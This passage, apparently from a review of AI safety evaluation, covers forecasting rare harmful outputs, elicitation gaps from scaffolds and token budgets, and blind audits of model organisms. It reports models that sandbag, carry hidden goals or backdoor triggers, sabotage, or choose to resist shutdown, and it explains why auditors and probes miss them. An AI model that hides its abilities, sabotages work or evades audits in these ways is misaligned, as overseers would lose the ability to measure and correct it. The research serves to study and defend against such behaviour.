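Angell and colleagues also had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, as different users might phrase them. The rewrites could change the risk of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, even though they were not attempts to trick the model. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful answer about once in 5,000 times. When asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", it gave one an estimated 45% of the time.

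Ordinary sampling confirmed the pattern. With 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests, and to 61% when the researchers used the riskiest rewrite of each. Selecting the worst of 25 versions makes the difference larger, but users collectively try far more than 25. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from another, and the overall risk depends heavily on the worst wordings anyone will use.

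### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to try to predict how bad the worst query will be in a much larger deployment. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Even when a model passes on every test query, these probabilities can differ enormously, and the pattern among the highest ones provides information about queries nobody has tried yet.

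To make the forecast, the researchers first measure p for each test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p. They take the ten highest scores and, for each, find S, the share of test queries that score at least as high. They then plot log S against the score.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives a reason to expect a simple pattern. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three families of curves. For one of them, the Gumbel family, the far end of this plot is a straight line:

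log S = a × score + b,

where a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel family partly by analogy with the regular way in which language models improve with more training. That is a reason to try it rather than a proof, and many but not all of their measured curves were straight.

The worst of n queries should score about as high as the top 1/n of all queries. Setting S to 1/n gives −log n = a × score + b, so the forecast score is

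score(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The equation in the paper has log n − b, which appears to be a mistake because it does not follow from the line before it.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has p = 0.000001 and the worst in 1,000 has p = 0.0001. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22, and the line through them has a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For 100,000 queries, the formula gives a score of −1.41, which converts to p = 0.017, or about 1.7%. With the printed sign, the formula would give about 99% for the worst query in 100, instead of the measured one in a million.

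Working with the powers of ten gives the same answer. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries changes p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, which divides the exponent by 1.5. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase divides it by 1.5 again, giving 10⁻²·⁶⁷ at 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%, at 100,000. Extrapolating magnifies small errors. If the worst query in 1,000 had half the stated p, the forecast would fall to 0.6%, and if it had twice the stated p, the forecast would rise to 3.9%. Fitting ten points instead of two helps, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts remain sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test set.

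The forecasting method was tested on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each. The method used at most 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the worse error for safety decisions, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

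The forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Many of these errors probably involved probabilities so small that the errors made little practical difference, since the average error in p itself was always below 0.02.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because a single run of the model is enough to compute it. This understates the danger, since a model can give away the same information in many other sentences. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku instead sampled at least 100 full answers per query and counted those containing a keyword that indicated harmful information. In some trials, no test query had more than a 50% chance of producing such an answer, but a later query did. The forecast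 predicted this in 75% of those trials.

### Which catastrophic risks the methods can reach

These methods need a behaviour that testers can name in advance, a judge that recognises it reliably, test inputs like those the model receives in use, and a tail that continues smoothly beyond the tested inputs. The catastrophic risk that comes closest to meeting these conditions is that a model will give someone known, dangerous information about a weapon in a single answer. Experts can specify the information and check answers for it, and developers can draw on past requests. But Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts against attackers who adapt, and those attackers matter most for this risk. Even an accurate forecast would cover only the model's answer, not the harm that might follow. Answers about a new type of weapon would also be hard to judge, because nobody can reliably tell from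 a written design whether the weapon would work.

Destructive accidents by agents meet some of the conditions. When Heron, the hypothetical agent, wipes a company's backups, the behaviour is easy to name and appears in the computer's logs. The main obstacle to importance sampling is length, because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If two models' probabilities differ by 1% on each token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of 1.6 over 50 tokens and by more than 10⁴³ over 10,000. In practice the differences partly cancel, but the longest texts in the main test by Yang and colleagues had 50 tokens, while an agent's task can run to many thousands. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues avoids the weights, but it requires running each task many times to measure its p.

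These experiments are poorly suited to measuring deliberate sabotage or attempts to escape human control, because testers can't list every form such behavior might take. Angell and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could do harm that its judge would miss. Jones and colleagues were, however, able to forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose options such as resisting a shutdown in multiple-choice questions, with up to 100,000 sets of background instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by only 0.05 on average, but the researchers note that these choices may not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

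A hidden trigger breaks the assumption of a smooth tail. Suppose that, in the worked example, one query in 50,000 contains a trigger that makes the harmful behaviour certain. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing the trigger, in which case the fitted line would still forecast 1.7% for the worst query in 100,000. But there is an 86% chance that at least one of those 100,000 queries contains the trigger. Safety training doesn't necessarily make the tail easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which applies extreme-value forecasts to agents, points out that training which lowers every risk score by the same factor leaves the shape of the tail unchanged, so the forecast may still be too low.

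Wu and Hilton posed the problem partly with hidden behaviour in mind. They suggested estimating the probability of a catastrophic action across a range of inputs so broad that anything the model could meet in use has some chance, however small, of appearing. Extrapolating from the model's internal activity might give this estimate without anyone having to find the trigger. So far, Wu and Hilton and then Parulekar and Liu have tried such estimates on single tokens from models with at most four layers.

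## How much ability ordinary testing leaves undiscovered

Repeating a test shows how often a model succeeds under one set of conditions. The same model may succeed under other conditions at a task it failed every time. The hypothetical Heron, for example, failed with industrial control systems until a user gave it better software and more time. Real models have shown elicitation gaps about this wide.

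### What changes a score when the model stays the same

In the first results from CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark, the older OpenAI model GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of the software flaws of one type. Researchers on another project then built a better scaffold, the program that gives a model tools and feeds the results back to it. With that scaffold, the same model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt, and all of them when it had several attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) uses this case to argue that tests cannot set an upper bound on a model's ability.

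The performance of more recent models still depends on their tools. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of judgements about scientific ideas, accuracy on one family of questions rose from almost zero to about two-thirds when models could use tools to work through the evidence. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI abilities, cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that elicitation mattered much more than model version on certain agent tasks.

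Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected reported gains from five kinds of techniques applied after a model's main training: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for further training. To compare the techniques, they estimated how much more computation the original training would have needed to raise the score by the same amount. For example, a small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3 on mathematics and factual questions, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computation. On those questions, the tools therefore helped at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

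Most of the techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute, and some as much as a more than 20-fold increase. Any extra training they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. Many of the gains also applied to only one kind of task. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models. Testers today get many of these gains automatically, and the remaining gap comes from newer techniques.

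The effects of further training, or fine-tuning, are harder to interpret than those of a new tool. Fine-tuning can easily undo a model's training to refuse. But if testers fine-tune the model on examples of the dangerous task itself, a higher score may reflect something the model has just learned. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a mathematical way to separate new learning from what the model already knew. For judging risk, it may matter more whether an attacker could get the same examples and do the same training.

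### Larger budgets for computation

The most detailed recent evidence concerns inference compute, the computation a model uses while it works. Evaluators usually cap it with a token budget, which covers the text an agent both reads and writes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent much of 2026 measuring the effect of raising that cap.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March, draws on private security tests by the institute and the company Irregular. Earlier models often stopped improving early, so a low cap on tokens hid little of their ability. Models released from November 2025 onwards kept improving with budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Their success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens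 produced the first solutions to about 8% of AISI's tasks.

AISI also built two simulated networks for longer attacks, a company network that takes 32 steps to attack and an industrial control system that takes seven. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports AISI's tests of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps at 10 million tokens. AISI later reported that it averaged 16 at the larger budget, so the 59% appears to be a relative increase, not a gain in percentage points. On the industrial system, even the best models averaged fewer than two steps.

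A token limit can also make a model fail a task it would otherwise solve reliably. AISI normally limits its shorter security tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under this limit. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

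Ordinary testing misses the most ability on long tasks because they need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent used to solve each of 289 security and software tasks with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long task took billions. AISI describes the relation as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. The token counts fit that exponent best if it describes how human time grows with tokens. At 0.7, a task that takes a person 60 times as long would need about 350 times as many tokens. Tasks vary widely around the trend, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

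AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from about two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task AISI listed for this suite in May was 12 hours. Even so, the two-hour figure would be a poor guide to what the model could do with the larger budget.

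Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* cautions against treating all of this as ability gained from extra computation, since larger tasks take people more work too. An agent that needs 30 million tokens for a 20-hour task may simply be doing 20 hours' worth of work, and a test that stops it after two million tokens ends before it can finish. This undercuts some claims about how much inference compute improves ability, but it is also another reason to avoid low token caps.

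### One model on both sides of a threshold

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at two million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the budget, those two points fix the line. The budget grows 25-fold, and log₁₀ 25 is about 1.4, so the score gains 25/1.4, or about 17.9 points, for every tenfold increase. With T as the budget in millions of tokens,

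score = 5 + 17.9 × log₁₀(T/2).

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 20% or more.

| Budget per attempt | Score | Extra safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 5% | No |
| 10 million | 17.5% | No |
| 20 million | 22.9% | Yes |
| 50 million | 30% | Yes |
| 100 million | 35.4% | Yes |

The line crosses 20% at about 14 million tokens, so testers would clear the model if they stopped at 10 million but not if they stopped at 20 million. The most expensive run in AISI's 50-million-token tests cost less than $60. At that price, the extra 10 million tokens would cost at most $12 an attempt. A whole evaluation costs much more, because testers must run many tasks several times each.

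Someone could also spend 50 million tokens on 25 separate attempts of two million each. If the 5% meant that every task had a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, 25 attempts would solve 72% of tasks. If the model always solved the same one task in 20 and never solved the others, 25 attempts would still solve only 5%. Testers need results for each task to tell these cases apart, because the average is the same in both.

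### Where extra computation did not help

AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues then tried the same simple methods outside security in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran three generations each of Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks. They raised the token budget, let the model summarise its earlier work when it ran out of room, and allowed up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, the software showed the model whether each answer was right or, for the medical benchmark, the answer's score.

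| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
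| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Gains were small on the two software benchmarks, partly because their usual budgets were already large. On security tasks, which the researchers analysed separately, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

HealthBench is the clear exception. Its usual budget is tiny, yet a budget 625 times larger made almost no difference. The software ended nearly every run because the model had given several equivalent answers in a row, and fewer than 1% of runs used up the budget. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the benchmark may depend on knowledge the models lack, or that the grader or scaffold may be lowering scores.

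The flat result here applies only to longer runs. When the researchers divided the same budget among ten separate attempts, the share of medical cases in which at least one answer reached a middling score rose from 50% to 78%. A patient would benefit only if someone could pick out the better answer. On FrontierMath and the two software benchmarks, the same split added only three to six points.

AISI's explanation is that computation helps most when an agent can check its own work. A program either runs or fails, so an agent can find its mistake and try again, whereas a model giving medical advice gets no such signal. This is supported by results on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated answers added 25 points when the software told the model whether it was right and only nine without that feedback. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models on general tasks.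 Gains from longer runs levelled off, and extra attempts helped less than they could have because the models had trouble recognising which of their answers were correct.

If the explanation is right, low budgets should hide more ability in hacking than in biology, where checking an answer often requires a laboratory experiment. McFadyen and colleagues did not test this prediction. They counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, which is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can see at once whether an attack has worked. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks.

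*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding runs that used more tokens were no more likely to succeed. This does not rule out that a higher token limit would allow some late successes, because an agent may use many tokens when it is stuck or the task is hard.

### Why testers have no natural place to stop

According to *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an earlier reasoning model trained to think for at most 100,000 tokens per task would typically stop improving at about that length. Some recent models continue to improve well past the lengths they reached in training. Tillman expects this to make testing for dangerous abilities much harder. Outsiders also seldom know how much computation a developer used per task.

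Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found diminishing returns in models from every period, with scores levelling off beyond some number of tokens. Models trained with more compute also did better at any given token budget, so inference compute did not fully replace training. However, most of these comparisons average the top models at each level of token use and do not follow one model as its budget grows. The levelling-off point also generally moved to larger budgets over time. Diminishing returns alone do not provide a stopping point, because the line in the worked example keeps rising even though each extra 5.4 points takes twice as many tokens as the last.

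A plateau also applies only to the set-up tested. A tester who sees a flat curve can stop adding tokens, but a new scaffold or a different way of choosing answers may still raise the score, and nobody can test techniques that do not exist yet. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task, and hence "no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done". They leave the right amount as an open question.

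### Safety margins

Developers can allow for undiscovered ability by acting before the measured score reaches the dangerous level. Davidson and colleagues proposed such a "safety buffer" in 2023, and Shah and colleagues describe developers setting its size in months or in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods.

A margin gives an upper bound only if it is larger than any later gain, and developers need a basis for choosing its size. In the worked example, a developer that tested at two million tokens and acted 15 points early would be covered up to about 14 million tokens. The margin for GPT-4 Turbo on the CyberSecEval flaws would have had to be 95 points. A buffer of four times the training computation would have been too small for most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed.

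A very large safety margin can work for a weak model. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, a 2019 model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and says that a developer must show a large margin because later scaffolding could make the model more capable. Developers often can't show such a margin for the strongest current models. Anthropic's strongest models already pass most of its quick biology tests, so any generous margin would put them over the threshold for dangerous ability. The developer would then have to rely on safeguards instead of the model's inability.

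### Scores reported as curves

AISI now reports results at several budgets, and Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* proposes that developers' safety frameworks should also account for realistic use at high budgets. METR (2026) likewise treats ability as a curve of score against spending, and draws agents' curves as flattening sooner than people's. If a curve is still rising at the highest budget tested, readers can see that the final score is only a lower bound. They can also use the curve to look up the score at whatever budget they think an attacker has.

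Long curves take a lot of compute to produce. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, and introduces a tool that stops a test when its estimate is precise or stable enough. The tool reduces waste, but a precise score for one set-up may still be far below what another set-up would produce.

Forecasting the rest of the curve from short runs would take even less compute. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs cut off at one million tokens, whereas the full evaluation used 535 runs of up to 50 million. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would be able to do. This is a serious weakness for catastrophic risk, because the most worrying task is usually one that no model has yet completed. An extrapolated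 curve is therefore a forecast for one set-up, and it can be too low.

### Matching a realistic attacker

The third proposal is for testers to at least match the effort, money, skill and tools of a plausible attacker. If they do and the model still fails the tasks, attackers with no more resources and no better methods are unlikely to succeed. Of the three proposals, this one comes closest to giving developers what they need to decide whether to release a model. The result still depends on testers making enough attempts, the tasks being sound and the model not underperforming on purpose.

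Shah and colleagues considered a stricter version, in which testers would put in more effort than the attacker, adjusted for the quality of that effort. They judged this probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. Their objection is reasonable for minor harms, but it is weaker where one success could be catastrophic and thousands of people can try for years after release. Attackers can also share a good scaffold, so the relevant comparison is with the best method in circulation rather than the average attacker's method.

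Testers often have less time with a model, and less access to it, than an attacker would. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside researchers get only days with a model, through a connection that limits how much they can use it. Giving test agents the tools an attacker would have can be dangerous. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute had given agents internet access to match what attackers have, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people or systems outside the test. AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened that access before resuming most of its work.

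Developers do not always say which attacker they have in mind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework half marks on this point. The framework listed prompts, fine-tuning and tools as elicitation methods, but did not show that they matched what an attacker would do.

Any such bound also becomes outdated as methods improve and computation gets cheaper. In the worked example, halving the price of tokens gives an attacker with a fixed budget another 5.4 points. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year, although part of that decline comes from newer models rather than cheaper use of old ones.

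A developer that runs a model on its own computers can repeat the tests when a better scaffold appears, and restrict access if the score has risen too far. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can no longer restrict their access to it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore argues that developers should do this elicitation before making a model available for download, and should publish the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, along with the test conditions.

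## Blind audits of models with hidden abilities or goals

Testers who fail to draw out an ability usually can't tell how much they have missed, because nobody knows the model's full ability. A blind audit avoids this problem. One team trains a model to have a particular hidden ability or goal, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. The organisers know the answer, so they can measure how often the auditors miss something. If they include harmless models, they can also measure how often the auditors raise false alarms. Kaur could only assume these two rates. Researchers call the specially trained models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people.

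### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models performed like much weaker ones. The locked abilities included writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. The researchers then tried to recover these abilities without the password, mainly by fine-tuning the models on worked examples of the task.

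For tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password.

When the demonstrations came from a weaker model that often made mistakes, much of the ability stayed hidden no matter how many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. The problem would be worse for abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody could write good demonstrations. The models' explanations of code mistakes also fell well short of the level the password unlocked, probably because the models could not imitate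 the reference explanations closely.

Testers who have no demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training reinforces the successful ones. This recovered most of the locked model's ability to write code, but it worked much less well for mathematics, where the model seldom produced a correct solution to reinforce.

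### Finding the models that underperform

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models they had locked. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could identify sandbagging models without being told which they were. AISI ran the study with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. A single auditing team of three or four people played two games, each with two sandbagging models and three harmless ones. The team estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, they had to give every sandbagger at least 90% and every harmless model at most 50%, with clear evidence for each accusation.

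The first game was a trial in which the opposing team made little effort to win. The auditors spent 40 person-hours on it. After finding plainly deliberate mistakes in one sandbagger's code, they put the chance that it was sandbagging at 91%, but they gave the other sandbagger only 49%. They gave no harmless model more than 30%, although an automated transcript reader had flagged one of them more often than any other model.

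The final game had sandbaggers that were harder to catch, and two of the harmless models had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes. For another 80 hours, they could also fine-tune the models.

| Model | What it was | Auditors' probability of sandbagging, before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
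|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on several tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

Before fine-tuning, the auditors were right about only one model in five. They wrote that they were confident "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Even their correct verdict on Oak was partly wrong, because they were most confident that it was sandbagging on a reasoning benchmark where it was not. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably gave exaggerated probabilities to meet the winning conditions.

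Yew shows how much the auditors' expectations mattered. It was a copy of the small, harmless model they were using for comparison, but padded to look bigger. They expected a model of its apparent size to do better, so they found its ordinary failures suspicious.

Most of the wrong verdicts came from trying different prompts. The auditors had assumed that changing the prompt would raise a sandbagger's score more than a harmless model's, but some harmless models gained more than Cedar, sometimes from prompts unrelated to the task. When the auditors read transcripts, they found nothing suspicious in Cedar's, but much that looked suspicious in those of the harmless models. Probes for deception singled out Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to the double negatives, and the auditors did not trust them enough to act on the result.

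Fine-tuning on one correct solution exposed Cedar and reduced suspicion of Maple, but the auditors also dropped their correct suspicion of Oak and finished with two right out of five. They did not have time to fine-tune any model on the hacking test, and fine-tuning Oak on two other tests had not raised its hacking score. Similarly, Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations from a subject they had never locked did little to unlock the subjects they had locked. Testers looking for a narrowly hidden ability may therefore need demonstrations of the dangerous task itself.

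### Methods tried after the answers were known

After the game, the researchers ran the fine-tuning that the auditors had missed. Oak's hacking score rose by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have exposed it. But the password raised the score by only 13 points, so the fine-tuning would have overstated how much Oak was hiding. Fine-tuning could also raise a harmless model's score. Baobab had gained ten points on a science test during the game, which is partly why the auditors kept suspecting it.

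They also tried three methods that the auditors had not used:

- **Probes trained to recognise sandbagging** would have been about as useful as the deception probes, and would still have missed Oak.
- **Adding random noise to a model's internal numbers** sometimes disrupts sandbagging and raises the score. The best score at any noise level averaged about 9% above normal on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% above on tasks where it was not, but the difference was too inconsistent to identify a sandbagger reliably.
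- **Sparse autoencoders**, which break a model's internal activity into components that people can try to interpret, found some related to errors and refusals in both sandbaggers. A component related to refusing unethical requests was also prominent in the original, harmless model, and the researchers disagreed about whether the method would have helped.

Signs of sandbagging are much easier to find in a model already known to be sandbagging, so none of these results counts as a blind detection.

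Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers focus on removing possible sandbagging by fine-tuning a model on correct solutions before measuring its dangerous abilities. This suits release decisions, which depend on what the model can do, not why it did badly earlier. But it requires good demonstrations, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. A model might also perform well during the fine-tuning and still underperform elsewhere.

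### Finding hidden goals

An auditor looking for a hidden goal has a more open-ended task, because there may be no test score to raise. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's work). Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Even if the teams had been interchangeable, one miss in four would be consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%, at 95% confidence. All four teams also studied the same model, so the result provides little evidence about other hidden goals. The audit did not include harmless models designed to mislead the teams, which Taylor and colleagues later added.

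Human auditors can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, but an automated agent can start afresh every time. In 2025 Anthropic reported that one such agent had found seven of ten planted behaviours.

Anthropic then tested a lighter version of the audit it runs before releasing a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly. He put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each harmless model.

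The agent's reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations but left it out of its overall summaries, and it didn't stand out in the averages because even the harmless models misbehaved fairly often. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Treutlein and colleagues believe the agent would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones.

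The sandbagging auditors spent 240 person-hours on five models and got two right, while this researcher got all five right in two hours. The main reason is probably that his saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did. Treutlein and colleagues say that sabotage would be much harder to find if it resembled honest mistakes, or if the model recognised the audit and behaved well during it.

### AuditBench

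Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on many more models. They trained 56 models from one base model, planting one of 14 behaviours in each and using four versions of the training for each behaviour. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models do not normally admit to the behaviour when asked. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions each model and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools.

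The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which raised this to 58%, has another model write varied text for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that examine or alter a model's internals were less successful overall. One meant to make the model more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%, because it often produced false confessions that misled the agent.

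How the researchers trained the models affected the results about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group, which had learned their behaviours from documents describing them. It succeeded in only 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more effectively not to confess. For the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the results worse. A developer that tried its tools only on the easiest group would be far too confident in them.

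Some misses happened even though a tool had produced the right clue. In one case, a tool pointed to programming-competition problems, a strong hint that the model was cheating on code tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The agent never used the basic version of the text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the audits where it was available. Better agents might therefore reduce the miss rate without new tools.

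AuditBench provides 896 audits for each set of tools, but they cover only 14 behaviours in one base model. Because every model has a hidden behaviour, the benchmark cannot measure false alarms.

### Whether planted traits resemble natural ones

A planted trait may be easier to find than one that develops in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal activity, while a natural trait might be spread more widely. In 2024 Anthropic built a detector that almost perfectly identified the questions on which a model with a planted trigger would write insecure code, but the company left open whether this would work for deception that arose naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this concern on very small models. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations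 to unlock as models locked afterwards, though the number needed was still small.

Planting a hidden behavior can also make it harder to detect. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about when or how to do it. A model that began sandbagging for its own reasons might have to work out when and how in writing, where a monitor could catch it. The opposing team was also trying to defeat the auditors, which is not an aim of ordinary training, so its models are a better guide to what a dishonest developer could achieve than to what is likely to happen by accident.

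Training a model to have a planted habit can also damage it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) used the logit lens to re-examine 19 small models with planted habits. This tool translates a model's internal activity into the words it is likely to produce. The habit was easier to read in models that still resembled the original, and how easily it could be read had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' scores on a general knowledge test. Damage from training may therefore make the tool look less effective than it would be on an undamaged model. The evidence is only correlational, and other forms of training left traces that made the planted habit unrealistically easy to find.

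The same 19 models come from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which found that changing the base model sometimes changed which training methods produced the most readable habits, while reordering the training data made little difference. The audits were also easier when the auditor could compare the altered model with the original. That comparison is less useful for a trait that arose naturally, because there may be no otherwise identical model that lacks it.

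In all these experiments, the auditors also knew that there might be something to find, and often roughly what it was. Taylor's team had to look for one kind of behaviour on at most five tests. An auditor of a new model doesn't know whether it has a hidden trait, or what kind. Such traits may also be rare, in which case most alarms will be false. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), people examined records of research instead of models. They knew that half the records were likely to be sabotaged, and still did little better than chance. If only 1% had been sabotaged, fewer than 2% of their accusations would have been correct.

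### What a measured miss rate is worth

The case for these experiments is that a rough miss rate is better than none. Without one, a developer whose audit finds nothing has no basis for saying how reassuring that is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden trait, that harmless models always pass the audit, and that the audit finds hidden traits at AuditBench's average rate for the easiest group. The chance that a model with the trait passes is then 48.7%, so after a clean audit the probability that the trait is there falls to

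(0.10 × 0.487) / (0.10 × 0.487 + 0.90) = 5.1%.

At the rate for the hardest group, it falls only to 8%. The developer doesn't know which group, if either, a natural trait would resemble, but the audit leaves at least half of the original concern under both assumptions.

A developer also learns more from failures in these experiments than from successes. A method that finds an easy planted trait may still miss a natural one, but missing a planted trait shows that the method can fail, so any claim that it would catch a natural trait needs other support. The two sandbagging games were too small to give a miss rate, and Taylor and colleagues don't claim one. But the games did show that auditors could spend 160 person-hours on five models and then recommend releasing just one, which was hiding its abilities.

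## Experiments on models that recognise a test

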